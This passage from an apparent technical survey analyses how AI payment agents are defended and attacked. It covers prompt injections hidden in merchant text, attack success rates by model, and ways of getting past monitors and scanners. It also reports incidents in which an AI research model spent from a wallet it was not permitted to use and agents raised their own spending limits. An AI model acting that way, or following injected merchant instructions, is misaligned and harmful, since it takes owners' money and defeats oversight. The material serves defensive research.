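The policy in the third step limits the loss that ordinary payments do not explain. Let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance of asset a, pₐ its price, and πₐ the amount that approved payees receive. The unexplained loss is:

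L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

A payment of $1,850 to an approved supplier gives L = 1,850 − 1,850 = 0. For a swap, L is the value paid out minus the value received. With V as the value leaving the wallet apart from approved payments, Ghosh's tests required:

L ≤ 3% of V + $25

loss so far in the session + L ≤ $5,000

In the swap of 10,000 dollar tokens for 8,911 euro tokens, the loss is $99 if the price source values the tokens at $1 and about $1.11 respectively. Ghosh allows each price to be wrong by 0.5% in either direction, and the post-condition allows the wallet to receive as few as 8,822 euro tokens. In the worst combination, the loss is about $297, below the limit of about $327, so the guard signs. If a large trade then cuts the output to 8,086 euro tokens, below the minimum, the wallet undoes the swap. Careful trading software would have set the same minimum, but here a manipulated agent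 cannot change it.

The solver has established that every result within the bounds satisfies the policy at every price in the range, and the wallet completes a transaction only if its result is within the bounds. Every completed transaction therefore satisfies the policy, whatever happened on the blockchain between the simulation and the execution. Nobody can intervene between the transaction and the final comparison, because the wallet performs both in one atomic step.

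The claim rests on five assumptions:

- The guard's code is correct, and the agent cannot sign without the guard.
- The wallet's contract implements the checks correctly.
- The token contracts report balances truthfully.
- True prices lie within the assumed range.
- The policy reflects what the owner wants.

It also does not guarantee that a legitimate transaction will complete. An attacker can move a price to make the agent's transactions fail, which wastes fees and delays the work, but the attacker still cannot take more than the bounds allow.

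Ghosh does not consider the solver essential for this policy. The worst case always lies at an extreme of the price and balance ranges, so simpler code could test those extremes. The solver becomes more useful if the owner adds rules that link several assets, such as a minimum total holding of stablecoins.

### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on a simulated blockchain with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The tests covered 14 types of attack and 12 types of legitimate activity, with ten variants of each. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no defence, more than $1 reached an attacker or was destroyed, or the attacker took over one of the wallet's vaults. This definition does not depend on the guard's policy, so the tests did not score the guard against its own rules.

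| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Legitimate scenarios passed (of 120) | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist of contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check, no post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without checks on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
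| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Fifty of the harmful scenarios involved state drift. Simulation alone missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40 and stopped the other ten only because they used an unlisted contract. With the full system, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50. In 30 of them, the attacker manipulated a price, replaced a contract's code or raised a token's fee after the check, and the wallet undid the transaction because it received too little.

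In ten more attacks, the agent paid an approved payee in a token whose owner could charge a fee on transfers. The attacker set the fee to zero during the simulation and then raised it to between 30% and 90%. The wallet's balance changed as predicted, so only the condition on the amount the payee received revealed the theft. Without that condition, all ten succeeded.

In the last ten drift scenarios, the attacker read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and looked for a profitable trade that still satisfied them. None existed, although the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario from an unguarded wallet. With a tolerance of 1%, trading fees of 0.3% each way made the attack unprofitable. With lower fees or a wider tolerance, an attacker could take a share of each swap up to roughly the tolerance.

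Simulation alone and the full system each stopped 81 of the 90 attacks that did not involve drift, so post-conditions made no difference to the prevention rate for those attacks. The gap between 57.9% and 93.6% therefore depends entirely on the share of drift attacks in the test, and Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions drift. A company whose agent mostly sends fixed amounts of an established stablecoin would probably gain much less from post-conditions than one whose agent trades.

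Ghosh designed both the scenarios and the guard, and says that the rates do not predict performance against real attacks. The reported 95% confidence interval of 88% to 97% is also too narrow, because the ten variants of an attack usually had the same outcome, which makes the results closer to 14 independent observations than 140. Ghosh reran the whole evaluation and got identical results, which shows that the software is consistent but does not replace a test by someone else.

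### The drain that stayed within the policy

In all nine attacks that the full system failed to prevent, a dishonest exchange paid slightly less than a fair price, and the agent traded there 20 to 30 times. Each swap lost about 1.8%, less than the 3% the policy allowed, so each satisfied its post-conditions. The $5,000 session budget stopped the agent after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. The reduction looks modest because the attack ended after 30 swaps at most. A longer attack would have taken more from an unguarded wallet, but the budget would still have limited the loss from a guarded one to $5,000 per session.

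An attacker who can continue into a new session gets a new budget. The allowlist stopped this attack because the exchange was not on it, but a dishonest exchange on the list could have continued the attack indefinitely.

### Adding a model that reviews intent

Ghosh also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model received the user's task and a readable version of the proposed transaction. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same scenarios.

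Giving the model the simulation's results left this rate unchanged but changed which attacks it caught. It detected all five fake exchanges instead of one, and approved 98% of legitimate scenarios instead of 85%. But when an exchange's owner replaced the code after the check, the model approved all five attacks after seeing a clean simulation, up from two without it. Five cases are too few to measure the size of the effect, but a clean simulation could plausibly mislead the model, because the simulation accurately described a state that no longer existed when the transaction ran.

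The model did flag risks that the guard did not. Without the simulation, it flagged all five cases where the agent proposed a large swap with no minimum output, before any attacker had acted. A company could use such a model to review a transaction's purpose and post-conditions to limit its result.

In a further 20 episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude model operated the wallet themselves, and some of the material they read contained malicious instructions. Most of these attacks failed because the models ignored them. But both models found a fake bridge, a service that claims to move assets between blockchains, in the documentation and proposed sending ether to it. The guard refused because value would have left the wallet and nothing would have come back. It would refuse a genuine bridge for the same reason unless the owner added a rule for it, and the protection would then depend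 on the owner's list of genuine bridges.

### What the checks cost

The post-conditions raised the computing work of a typical transaction by 46%. With ether at $2,500, Ghosh estimates the extra fee at $0.10 to $3.08, depending on how busy the network is. That fee is minor for a $10,000 swap but prohibitive for a ten-cent purchase, although secondary networks usually charge much lower fees. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide, and at most 0.51 seconds, on a local test network with little communication delay.

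The guard refused three legitimate transactions, all swaps of more than $100,000. They cost between 2.2% and 2.6%, below the 3% limit, but their worst-case cost within the price range exceeded that limit. With a narrower range, the guard would accept them, but the true price would be more likely to fall outside the range, where the guarantee no longer applies.

False alarms were more common in longer sessions. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, and 183 of the 200 went through. The budget blocked nine because ordinary trading costs had used up the $5,000, and the loss limit blocked four large swaps. The other four would have failed anyway. When market prices in the test drifted from the guard's fixed price source, only 155 went through. An agent that mainly pays approved suppliers would have less trouble with the budget, since those payments do not count as losses.

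### What the combination still trusts

The guard does not prevent losses on payments to an approved supplier that the policy allows, because it counts a $1,900 payment for worthless work as a loss of zero. The policy also covers only the assets and actions that its author listed. Proof-Gated Signing does not track digital collectibles, and it does not check signed messages that someone else submits later. This second gap affects x402, because an EIP-3009 authorisation is such a message. A company would need a separate check, such as a token for the exact payment, before its wallet signed one.

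Suppose the **price source** overstates the value of the euro token by 10%. A swap of 10,000 dollar tokens for 8,100 euro tokens, when a fair price would be 9,000, then appears to cost the company $100 instead of $1,000. The solver approves the swap and the wallet enforces the approved terms exactly. The session budget uses the same wrong price, so the agent could repeat the swap more than 40 times before the budget stopped it, and the company would actually lose over $40,000.

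The post-conditions in a signed transaction are built in, because the wallet cannot complete the transaction without meeting them. But the wallet in Ghosh's tests does not require every transaction to include post-conditions. It also has an entry point without these checks, which anyone with the key can use. If the guard goes down, no payment is signed, but an agent that obtains the key can bypass the guard. Ghosh suggests changing the wallet to accept only guarded transactions, which would make the requirement to include post-conditions part of settlement.

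The guard's own code is only about 300 lines long, which suits Anderson's condition that people must be able to verify the whole mechanism. But it relies on a solver and a blockchain simulator, which are much larger. The original version of the guard's own code also had a serious mistake. It credited payees with the amount the agent meant to send instead of the amount they received, so a token's owner could take a share of each payment without the guard recording a loss. An independent audit found the error by comparing the code with the theorem. The proof covered the policy as written, which used the intended amount.

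## When the agent is misled but the payment is valid

A guard such as Ghosh's can prove that a payment satisfies the owner's policy, but not that the agent chose the right thing to buy. Suppose the invoice company asks its agent to buy an office printer for no more than $2,000. An approved seller lists two suitable models, at $1,400 and $1,900, and a false statement in a product description leads the agent to choose the $1,900 one. The seller signs an order for a real product at its listed price, the agent signs the mandates, and the payment is within the cap, so every check passes even though the company has spent $500 more than it needed to.

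A valid signature shows which key approved the order and that nobody has altered the order since, but not why the agent chose the product. AP2 does not specify how a shopping agent works out what its user wants, and the agent fills in the mandates only after it has done so. An attacker who misleads the agent before it signs therefore doesn't need to forge anything.

### Early evidence and a catalogue of threats

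In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Gupta gave a small first demonstration using version 0.1 of AP2. They built a shopping system from four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested it on one task, finding outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary product descriptions, the system ranked suitable shoes first. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the system ranked that product first in all ten runs. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the effect of the instructions is less certain.

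The researchers also played a dishonest user seeking other customers' data, and the system disclosed some in two of ten runs. All the mandates remained cryptographically valid. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate, and this result is consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. First place in a ranking also does not guarantee a purchase, because the user still has to approve the order in the mode they tested.

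In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues published a catalogue of 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2. They gave each threat five scores, one for each of five ways of deploying AP2, such as a marketplace or a system in which buyer and seller share tools. For each score, they averaged two ratings out of ten, one for the severity of the flaw and one for how much using an AI agent makes it worse. They then multiplied the average by 0.97 because the evidence came from demonstrations, not live attacks. Eight threats scored 7.0 or more, which counts as high, in at least one kind of deployment.

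| What the attack corrupts | Threats | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| The information on which the agent bases its decision | 10 | 2 |
| The authority behind a signature or request | 9 | 1 |
| The software, tools and directories that the system trusts | 13 | 3 |
| The link between what the user authorised and what the system executes | 9 | 1 |
| The evidence of who was responsible | 7 | 1 |

The threat closest to the printer example, in which misleading material reaches the agent before it signs, scored 7.2:

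(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Lowering the second rating by half a point would have made it 6.9, which counts as medium. Eight independent raters applied the same method to a sample of the threats and agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, so the method gives consistent results. The scores rank how serious the threats would be without defences and do not estimate how often an attack would succeed.

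One of the study's demonstrations shows how an attacker can widen the limit itself. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. Information from the seller leads the agent to draft a mandate that allows up to $80 and names no permitted payee. A second agent, meant to compare the draft with the request, raises no objection because a software update has loosened its instructions. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as headroom for checkout, and the user accepts it. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment passes every check.

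Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, outside any language model, compare the draft with the user's limit. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and state when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. It should also refuse a maximum above the user's limit. A seller's text may include a price or a fee, but the system should never treat it as a reason to raise a limit.

### How often the attacks succeeded

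Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured how often attacks succeeded against Google's unmodified sample software for version 0.2 in September 2026. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant that controls its product descriptions, the sequence in which its products appear and the contents of the orders it signs, but not the agent's model or the user's wallet. They tested three families of attack on the low-cost Gemini Flash-Lite models that the sample agents use by default.

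| Attack | What goes wrong | Model | Runs | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup attack ("Vault Whisper") | The agent retrieves another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
| Cart attack ("Branded Whisper") | The signed order differs from what the merchant displayed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| Choice attack ("Selection Whisper") | The agent picks a dearer product than it needs to | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63–81%) |

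The choice attack's rate was measured on the successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model used for the other two attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite itself, the choice attack succeeded 23.3% of the time. A company that upgraded to the successor would have made its agent three times as likely to fall for this attack, without changing any payment rule.

The researchers also improved the wording of the attacks over several rounds. The lookup attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and the cart attack's rose from 14% to 34% to 56%. The final figures therefore apply to a persistent attacker who can test attacks in advance. They scored the choice attack by the agent's recommendation, which a user who was present could still reject.

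The choice attack's success rate varied widely between models. It ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, and the more capable Pro models did no better than many cheaper ones. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked the merchant's claim or suggested a third product. In a separate test of the lookup attack on eight models, with 20 runs each, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

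Louck and colleagues conclude that a model's maker, price and general ability are not reliable signs of how well it resists attacks. That is a serious problem for a protocol's owner, who does not control which models other companies use. A single company is in a better position because it can test its own agent before each upgrade. The researchers have published their test scenarios, and running the 1,440 core scenarios on eight models cost them $7.35. However, developers can train models on public scenarios, so a good score may not carry over to new attacks.

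The most resistant models in one test were not always safe in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed a merchant's hidden instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%), but acted on a false factual claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The scenarios differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible reason for the gap is that developers train models to ignore commands in a web page or document, but a shopping agent has to use the facts it finds there and cannot easily tell which are false.

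The choice attack also worked beyond AP2, succeeding in 30 of 30 runs with one other system for connecting agents and 29 of 30 with another. In the same number of runs without the false claim, the agents never picked the more expensive product. The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials when it found it on a web page. Agents normally receive merchant data the second way, so filtering what users type gives them little protection.

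### Which attacks leave a trace

Louck and colleagues also designed a defence called A-VIP. Its main checks compare what the agent did with what the user or the listing allowed, rather than assessing whether a merchant's text is honest. They can detect an attack only if it causes a mismatch between the two.

The lookup attack resembles the case of Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority on a file that the user had no right to change. In the sample software, the agent requests payment methods by giving the wallet service a customer's email address, and a misled agent can give someone else's. A-VIP removes the address from the request, so the agent cannot name another customer. The wallet service instead identifies the customer from the login session and issues a single-use token tied to that session, the order and one merchant. The researchers acknowledge that the service could also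 prevent the leak by refusing requests for any account except the one logged in, but their token also cannot be used for another order or at another merchant. They reported the flaw, and the protocol's vendor accepted it as a bug of moderate severity.

The cart attack leaves a mismatch in the signed order. When the agent displays products, A-VIP records each one's identifier, price and currency. It later refuses an order in any of these cases:

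- The order contains an item that the merchant did not display.
- A price or currency differs from the recorded one.
- The quantity is higher than the user requested.
- The total does not equal the sum of the lines.
- The money would go to someone other than the merchant that displayed the item.

These rules, together with checks against reused mandates, stopped all seven kinds of altered order in the study. The rules are comparisons and simple sums, so a policy engine could run them, and rewording an attack does not help it get past them.

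The researchers report no false alarms from these checks, but the evidence is limited because the 68 orders they cite were not a sample of ordinary purchases. They came from successful choice attacks, which match the listing by design. The rules allow tax, shipping and discounts on separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user authorised them. But if a shop legitimately raised a price between display and checkout, the order would fail until the agent displayed the new price.

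The choice attack leaves no mismatch, because the order contains a displayed product at its displayed price. The fixed checks accepted all 68 of those orders, so A-VIP can only bring the choice to the user's attention. If the request states no budget and the order contains a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request, the user has to confirm it.

This rule inevitably flagged all 68 orders because every promoted product cost more than the alternative. It would miss a harmful product offered at the lowest price. It also raises false alarms. The researchers tested 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, and the rule triggered a confirmation request for all 16 that stated no budget and none of the eight that did.

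Suppose users state no budget, one purchase in 200 results from a choice attack, and in 30% of the others the agent legitimately chooses a more expensive product. If each of these purchases triggered a prompt, the user would see about 60 unnecessary prompts for each useful one. Approval fatigue could easily lead the user to approve the purchase caused by the attack too.

Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget, which they say removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. But the protection is weaker unless the budget is tight. Under their rule, the invoice company's $2,000 budget would count as approval of the $1,900 printer, so nobody would see a prompt and the company would lose the $500. If the budget were $1,500, an ordinary limit on the amount would block that printer anyway.

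### Do AP2's constraints bound the worst case?

AP2 relies on constraints to limit the damage a misled agent can do. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, but that enforcing the constraints keeps the worst financial and logical effects "strictly bounded".

That argument assumes that someone has set the constraints. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present creates both mandates with no constraints, and that AP2's software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. The omission is partly excusable because a user who is present approves the exact order. But the user's attention is then the only protection, and the approval screen may show a $1,900 printer without showing the $1,400 one the agent passed over.

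The sample agent that acts while the user is absent sets a list of permitted payees and an amount range. Louck and colleagues applied these two constraints to orders that 27 models had produced when attacked with false factual claims.

| Effect of the attack | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The money goes to a different payee | 634 | The payee list refused all of them |
| The price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price refused all of them |
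| The order gains an unrequested item, with the same total | 597 | The maximum accepted all of them |
| The agent chooses a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum refused all of them, but a generous one would not |

AP2's argument therefore holds for the amount, as long as the other parties enforce the maximum and the user's own figure reaches the mandate unchanged, unlike in the camera example.

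The argument is weaker for the choice of product. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets a user restrict which items an order may contain, and a user who listed only the $1,400 printer would block both the more expensive model and any unrequested extras. But a mandate that allows any suitable printer gives the merchant's software no basis for refusing the wrong one. If the user will be away during the purchase, AP2 also requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy before the user leaves. This can expose a misunderstanding of the request, but not a false claim that the agent reads later. A merchant can bring the user back if the request names no specific product, but a merchant that profits from the substitution has no reason to do so.

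Constraints do not limit what data the lookup attack can expose. The agent requests payment methods before there is an order or a mandate to check, so even a zero-dollar maximum would not prevent the leak. AP2's measures against credential theft apply later, when the wallet service releases a credential for a particular payment.

Many small losses can also add up within the limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include a total budget and conditions on repeated use. Suppose the invoice company gives its agent a budget of $40,000 a month, and sellers mislead it into paying $1,900 instead of $1,400 on 20 purchases. The agent spends $38,000, which is within the budget, and the company loses $10,000. As with the dishonest exchange in Ghosh's tests, the same loss can happen again with each new budget.

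### What each safeguard adds

A tighter limit reduces what a choice attack can take, whichever model the agent uses. If the product works as described, then:

extra cost ≤ maximum price − price of the cheapest suitable product

A maximum of $2,000 would let the invoice company overpay by up to $600 for its printer, while a maximum of $1,500 would reduce that to $100. But if the price of the cheaper printer rose to $1,550, the purchase would fail and someone would have to raise the limit. A tight limit also gives little protection against a seller who delivers something worthless, because the whole payment is then a loss.

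A judging monitor can examine the choice itself, for example by checking why the agent passed over a cheaper printer. But the monitor may read the same false claim and accept it, much as the reviewing model in Ghosh's tests relied on a clean simulation. Scanning for suspicious wording is also unreliable. A-VIP includes a text scanner as a secondary check, but when language models rewrote the attacks, 79% of the cart attacks and 17% of the lookup attacks got past it. The scanner also blocked 12% of a small set of harmless but unusual texts.

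The monitor would do better with evidence the seller does not control, such as the manufacturer's website, prices at other shops or the company's earlier purchases. Information from the agent can be unreliable too. Aviv and colleagues found that AP2's sample software lets the shopping agent supply its own risk information alongside the payment mandate, and that no party checks where it came from. A fraudster running the agent could report a low risk and avoid a further identity check. The researchers recommend accepting such information only if an authorised source has signed it.

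A more precise mandate lets fixed code check part of the choice. If the company specifies the model number, quantity, seller's account and maximum price, a false claim about another printer cannot change what the agent can buy. But someone has to choose the printer first, which is some of the work the company wanted to delegate. If that model is out of stock, the agent needs a new mandate. Precise mandates therefore suit repeat purchases, and a company could leave the choice open where suitable products differ little in price.

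Paying invoices is easier to specify than shopping, because the company has usually decided what to buy before the bill arrives. Its purchasing software can take the supplier, account number and agreed amount from the purchase order and supplier records, and create the mandate before the agent reads the invoice. A forged $1,900 invoice for work nobody ordered would have no matching mandate, even though it is below the $2,000 cap. An invoice without a purchase order would still need a person or a judging monitor to decide whether the company owes the money.

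## What survives when a component is taken over

In the attacks on AP2 agents, the attacker controlled what the agent read, and the rest of the payment system worked as intended. An attacker who takes over another part of the system can often steal more. How much more depends on which part is taken over and where the limits are. Suppose the invoice company is choosing between three designs, each of which allows its agent to spend up to $2,000 per payment and $40,000 a week from an account holding $500,000.

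- **Built-in design.** The money is in a smart-contract wallet whose code enforces both limits on the agent's key. An administrator can lower a limit or cancel a key immediately, but the wallet waits 48 hours before it raises a limit or accepts a new key. The administrator cannot pay anyone directly.
- **Monitored design.** The account accepts any payment signed with its one unrestricted key. A signing service holds the key and signs only what a policy service approves. An administrator can change the policy service's limits immediately.
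- **Combined design.** The money is in the smart-contract wallet, the signing service holds the wallet's restricted key, and the policy service must approve each payment first. The wallet and the policy service have different administrators.

The table shows the most an attacker could take in one week if nobody noticed and no payment was reversible. It assumes the attacker can also submit payment requests.

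| What the attacker controls | Built-in design | Monitored design | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| The software that runs the agent | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| The signing key | $40,000 | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| The policy service | Not used | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| An administrator's account | $500,000, after 48 hours | $500,000 | Policy service: $40,000. Wallet: $500,000, after 48 hours |
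| The screen on which an administrator approves changes | $500,000, after 48 hours | $500,000 | Policy service: $40,000. Wallet: $500,000, after 48 hours |
| The contract that enforces the limits | $500,000 | Not used | $40,000 or $500,000, depending on the fault |

Where the table shows $40,000, the loss grows by that amount each week until someone stops the attacker. Where it shows $500,000, the attacker can empty the account in a single payment.

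### The agent, its software and its key

An attacker who fully controls the agent's model can choose the payee, the amount and the timing, but can still only propose payments. The attacker can take at most $40,000 within the limits, through 20 payments of $2,000. A list of approved accounts or a monitor that judges payments might stop some of these and reduce the loss.

The software around the model stores the model's instructions, calls its tools and passes on its proposals. An attacker who takes over this software gains little if the software has no more authority than the model. But if the software also applies the limits or holds the unrestricted key, the loss in the monitored design rises to $500,000. Mao and colleagues call for keeping the model's reasoning strictly separate from the custody of keys, and warn that a layer that checks the agent's output needs its own protection against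 being bypassed.

The table also assumes that the agent cannot reach any other source of money. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a crypto trading app. To test the app, the model needed to pay fees on one of Ethereum's test networks, and it paid them from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value. But if the invoice company left the login for its main bank account on the agent's machine, a cap on the agent's wallet would not protect that account.

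The built-in and monitored designs differ most when someone steals the signing key. In the monitored design, a thief with the key can bypass the policy service and send $500,000 in a single payment. A smart-contract wallet, which has the limits built in, applies them to the thief as well as the agent.

Taking over the policy service has a similar effect. In the monitored design, the attacker can make it approve any payment, and the signing service will sign it. In the combined design, the wallet still rejects any payment over $2,000.

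### A wallet run through an AI agent

Bankr is a service whose AI carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in plain language. It creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In May 2026, an attacker used a disguised message to make Grok post a transfer command, and Bankr carried it out.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at about $150,000 in tokens, while The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* gives about $200,000. Bankr's founder said about 80% had since been returned. He also said whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. A public reply from Grok was enough to authorise a payment, so the attacker didn't need to steal a key.

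At least two restrictions could have prevented the transfer. One was a monitored limit that had previously stopped Bankr from acting on Grok's replies, to prevent this kind of manipulation. The Insider reports that the developers did not carry it over into the latest version of the agent.

The other restriction limited the wallet's transfer rights. CryptoSlate found that a membership token in the wallet had expanded those rights, and BeInCrypto describes the token as a gift that the attacker used. If that account is right, someone other than the owner could expand the wallet's rights by sending it a token. A cap in the wallet's own code would have stayed in force after the software update, but only if a gift could not raise it.

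### An approval screen that showed the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit were making a scheduled transfer between two of the company's wallets. The sending wallet required signatures from at least three authorised people, who used a web interface from a company called Safe. Attackers had taken over a Safe developer's laptop, according to Safe's statement in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

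The attackers used this access to alter the interface. Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer but signed a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet's code. Bybit (2025) reported losing more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI stated in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) that the thieves had quickly spread some of the assets across thousands of addresses.

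In this case, the wallet correctly enforced its limit of requiring three signatures, but this gave little protection because the signers all relied on the same interface. A spending cap in the wallet's code would not have helped for long either, since the attackers could replace that code.

Rivas and colleagues consider the wallet far more general than Bybit needed. Bybit mainly had to transfer assets, but the wallet could also run code from any other contract and give that code full authority over the wallet. If the wallet could only have made transfers, the attackers could not have used a disguised request to run such code. Rivas and colleagues also suggest that an internal service checking each transaction against preset policies might have prevented the theft. The service would have to check the signed transaction itself, because the description on the screen was false.

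Signing devices with their own displays can help even when an attacker controls the signer's laptop. However, the standard format for readable requests does not decode an instruction nested inside another, so the signer might see a string of code instead of a plain warning. The invoice company could reduce this problem by using a wallet that accepts only a few types of request, so that the administrator's device could display "raise weekly limit to $500,000". The 48-hour wait would also give a colleague using a different device time to notice the change and cancel it.

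### Who can change the limits

A spending cap does not restrain anyone who can raise it, even when the cap works as designed. The theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, shows how this can happen. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, quotes Drift's announcement that the attacker had achieved a "rapid takeover" of its Security Council's administrative powers.

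A change needed approval from two of the council's five members. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the attacker misled two members into signing administrative transactions in advance and used these to take control. Administrators were entitled to relax the platform's withdrawal protections, so the attacker could do this without any malfunction. The attacker also had the platform accept a new token as collateral at an inflated price, and withdrew valuable assets against it.

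Drift had adopted the two-signature arrangement on 27 March 2026, five days before the theft, with no delay between approving a change and applying it. QuillAudits, another security company, argues that monitoring should have flagged this arrangement as high-risk for a platform holding more than $550 million. According to wublock's *Drift Loses $285 Million*, Drift also blames a type of Solana transaction that let the attacker hold the signed approvals and use them later. An expiry time on approvals to change limits would therefore help, as it does on payments.

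**How many people must agree.** Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each of five administrators, independently of the others. With q as that chance, the probability of deceiving at least two is:

1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴ = 8.1%

If a change needs three approvals instead of two, the probability falls to 0.9%. But a higher threshold makes legitimate changes harder. If each administrator is unavailable 20% of the time, the company will be short of approvers 0.7% of the time when it needs two and 5.8% of the time when it needs three.

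These figures no longer hold if one attack can deceive every approver, as the altered interface did at Bybit. Mao and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents that approve each other's payments, because a single attack might work on all of them if they use the same underlying model. Two approvers who use different devices and different sources of information could be safer than three who rely on the same interface.

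Delaying changes to the spending cap protects the money only if someone learns of a change and can cancel it before it takes effect. The wallet should notify people other than the administrator who requested the change, and let any of them stop it. The delay also holds up legitimate payments. For example, the agent must wait two days to pay a supplier's genuine $9,000 invoice if it exceeds the cap. The company could avoid most of these delays by giving known large suppliers their own caps in advance.

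Lowering a limit needs much less protection than raising one. An intruder who sets the cap to zero can stop payments to suppliers but gains no money by it, so one person should be able to lower a limit at any hour.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents able to reach the approval channel sometimes raised their own spending limits. It also proves that a service cannot reliably tell a person's approval from the agent's if everything the person sends passes through a machine the agent controls. The approval has to come from a trusted device outside the agent's reach, and that device must be able to prove that it created its signing key, because otherwise the service cannot distinguish that key from one the agent made. The paper's method authenticates the approval but does not ensure that the person reads the request carefully.

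A company can also raise a limit without changing the number. Adding a payee, registering another key, replacing the wallet's code, choosing a new price source and refilling a prefunded account can all increase the amount an attacker could take. An attacker will add a key rather than change the cap if changing the cap requires two people and a delay and adding a key requires neither.

### When the contract itself is faulty

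In the built-in design, only the wallet's code enforces the limits. If the code fails to count some types of payment toward the weekly total, an attacker with the agent's key can keep making those payments until the account is empty. The payee error that an audit found in Ghosh's guard was of this general kind.

The combined design can survive a counting mistake, because the policy service keeps its own total and refuses payments once that total reaches $40,000, but only if the two components don't share the faulty code. If a worse fault let someone withdraw money without a valid signature, the policy service would never receive the request, and the company could lose all $500,000.

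Using a popular contract has advantages, since more people have examined it and attackers have had longer to try to break it. But one fault can affect many customers. Mao and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Virtuals, a platform for creating AI agents, that could have affected every agent launched in the same way. AI systems that search for faults in contracts could help either owners or thieves.

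A card issuer that enforces the company's limits plays the same role as the contract. An attacker who controlled the issuer's systems could approve charges above the cap, up to whatever the funding account allowed.

Prefunding also limits the company's loss from an unknown fault. If the contract holds only the week's $40,000, every $500,000 loss in the table falls to $40,000. An attacker who can also trigger top-ups could take more, so the wallet's administrator should not control top-ups.

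### Revoking access and repairing a limit

If a thief steals the restricted key to a smart-contract wallet, the administrator can cancel that key and leave the money where it is. In the monitored design, switching off the policy service doesn't stop a thief who has stolen the unrestricted key, so the company has to move the money to a new account before the thief takes it.

Bankr faced this uncertainty in a separate incident. On 19 May 2026, it announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, and it halted all swaps, transfers and token launches. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports competing explanations. The founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed manipulation of the AI agent, whereas one victim saw no sign of a login to his account and suspected that the attacker had obtained the keys. Halting the service would stop a manipulated agent but not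 someone with the keys. Bankr also told affected users to move their remaining assets to new wallets, which was sensible while the cause was unknown.

A faulty rule is usually easier to fix in a policy service, where an engineer can correct a payee list or a price source in minutes without moving any money. Mao and colleagues describe the opposite trade-off for limits on a blockchain, which resist tampering but require a transaction for each change, with its fee and delay.

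However, an intruder can change a hosted component as quickly as an engineer can. In the Bybit case, investigators found that the malicious code had disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025). Inspecting the live interface after that would have revealed nothing wrong, so the investigators had to find the code in saved browser data. The invoice company should keep a record of every change to its policy service where the service's administrators cannot edit it.

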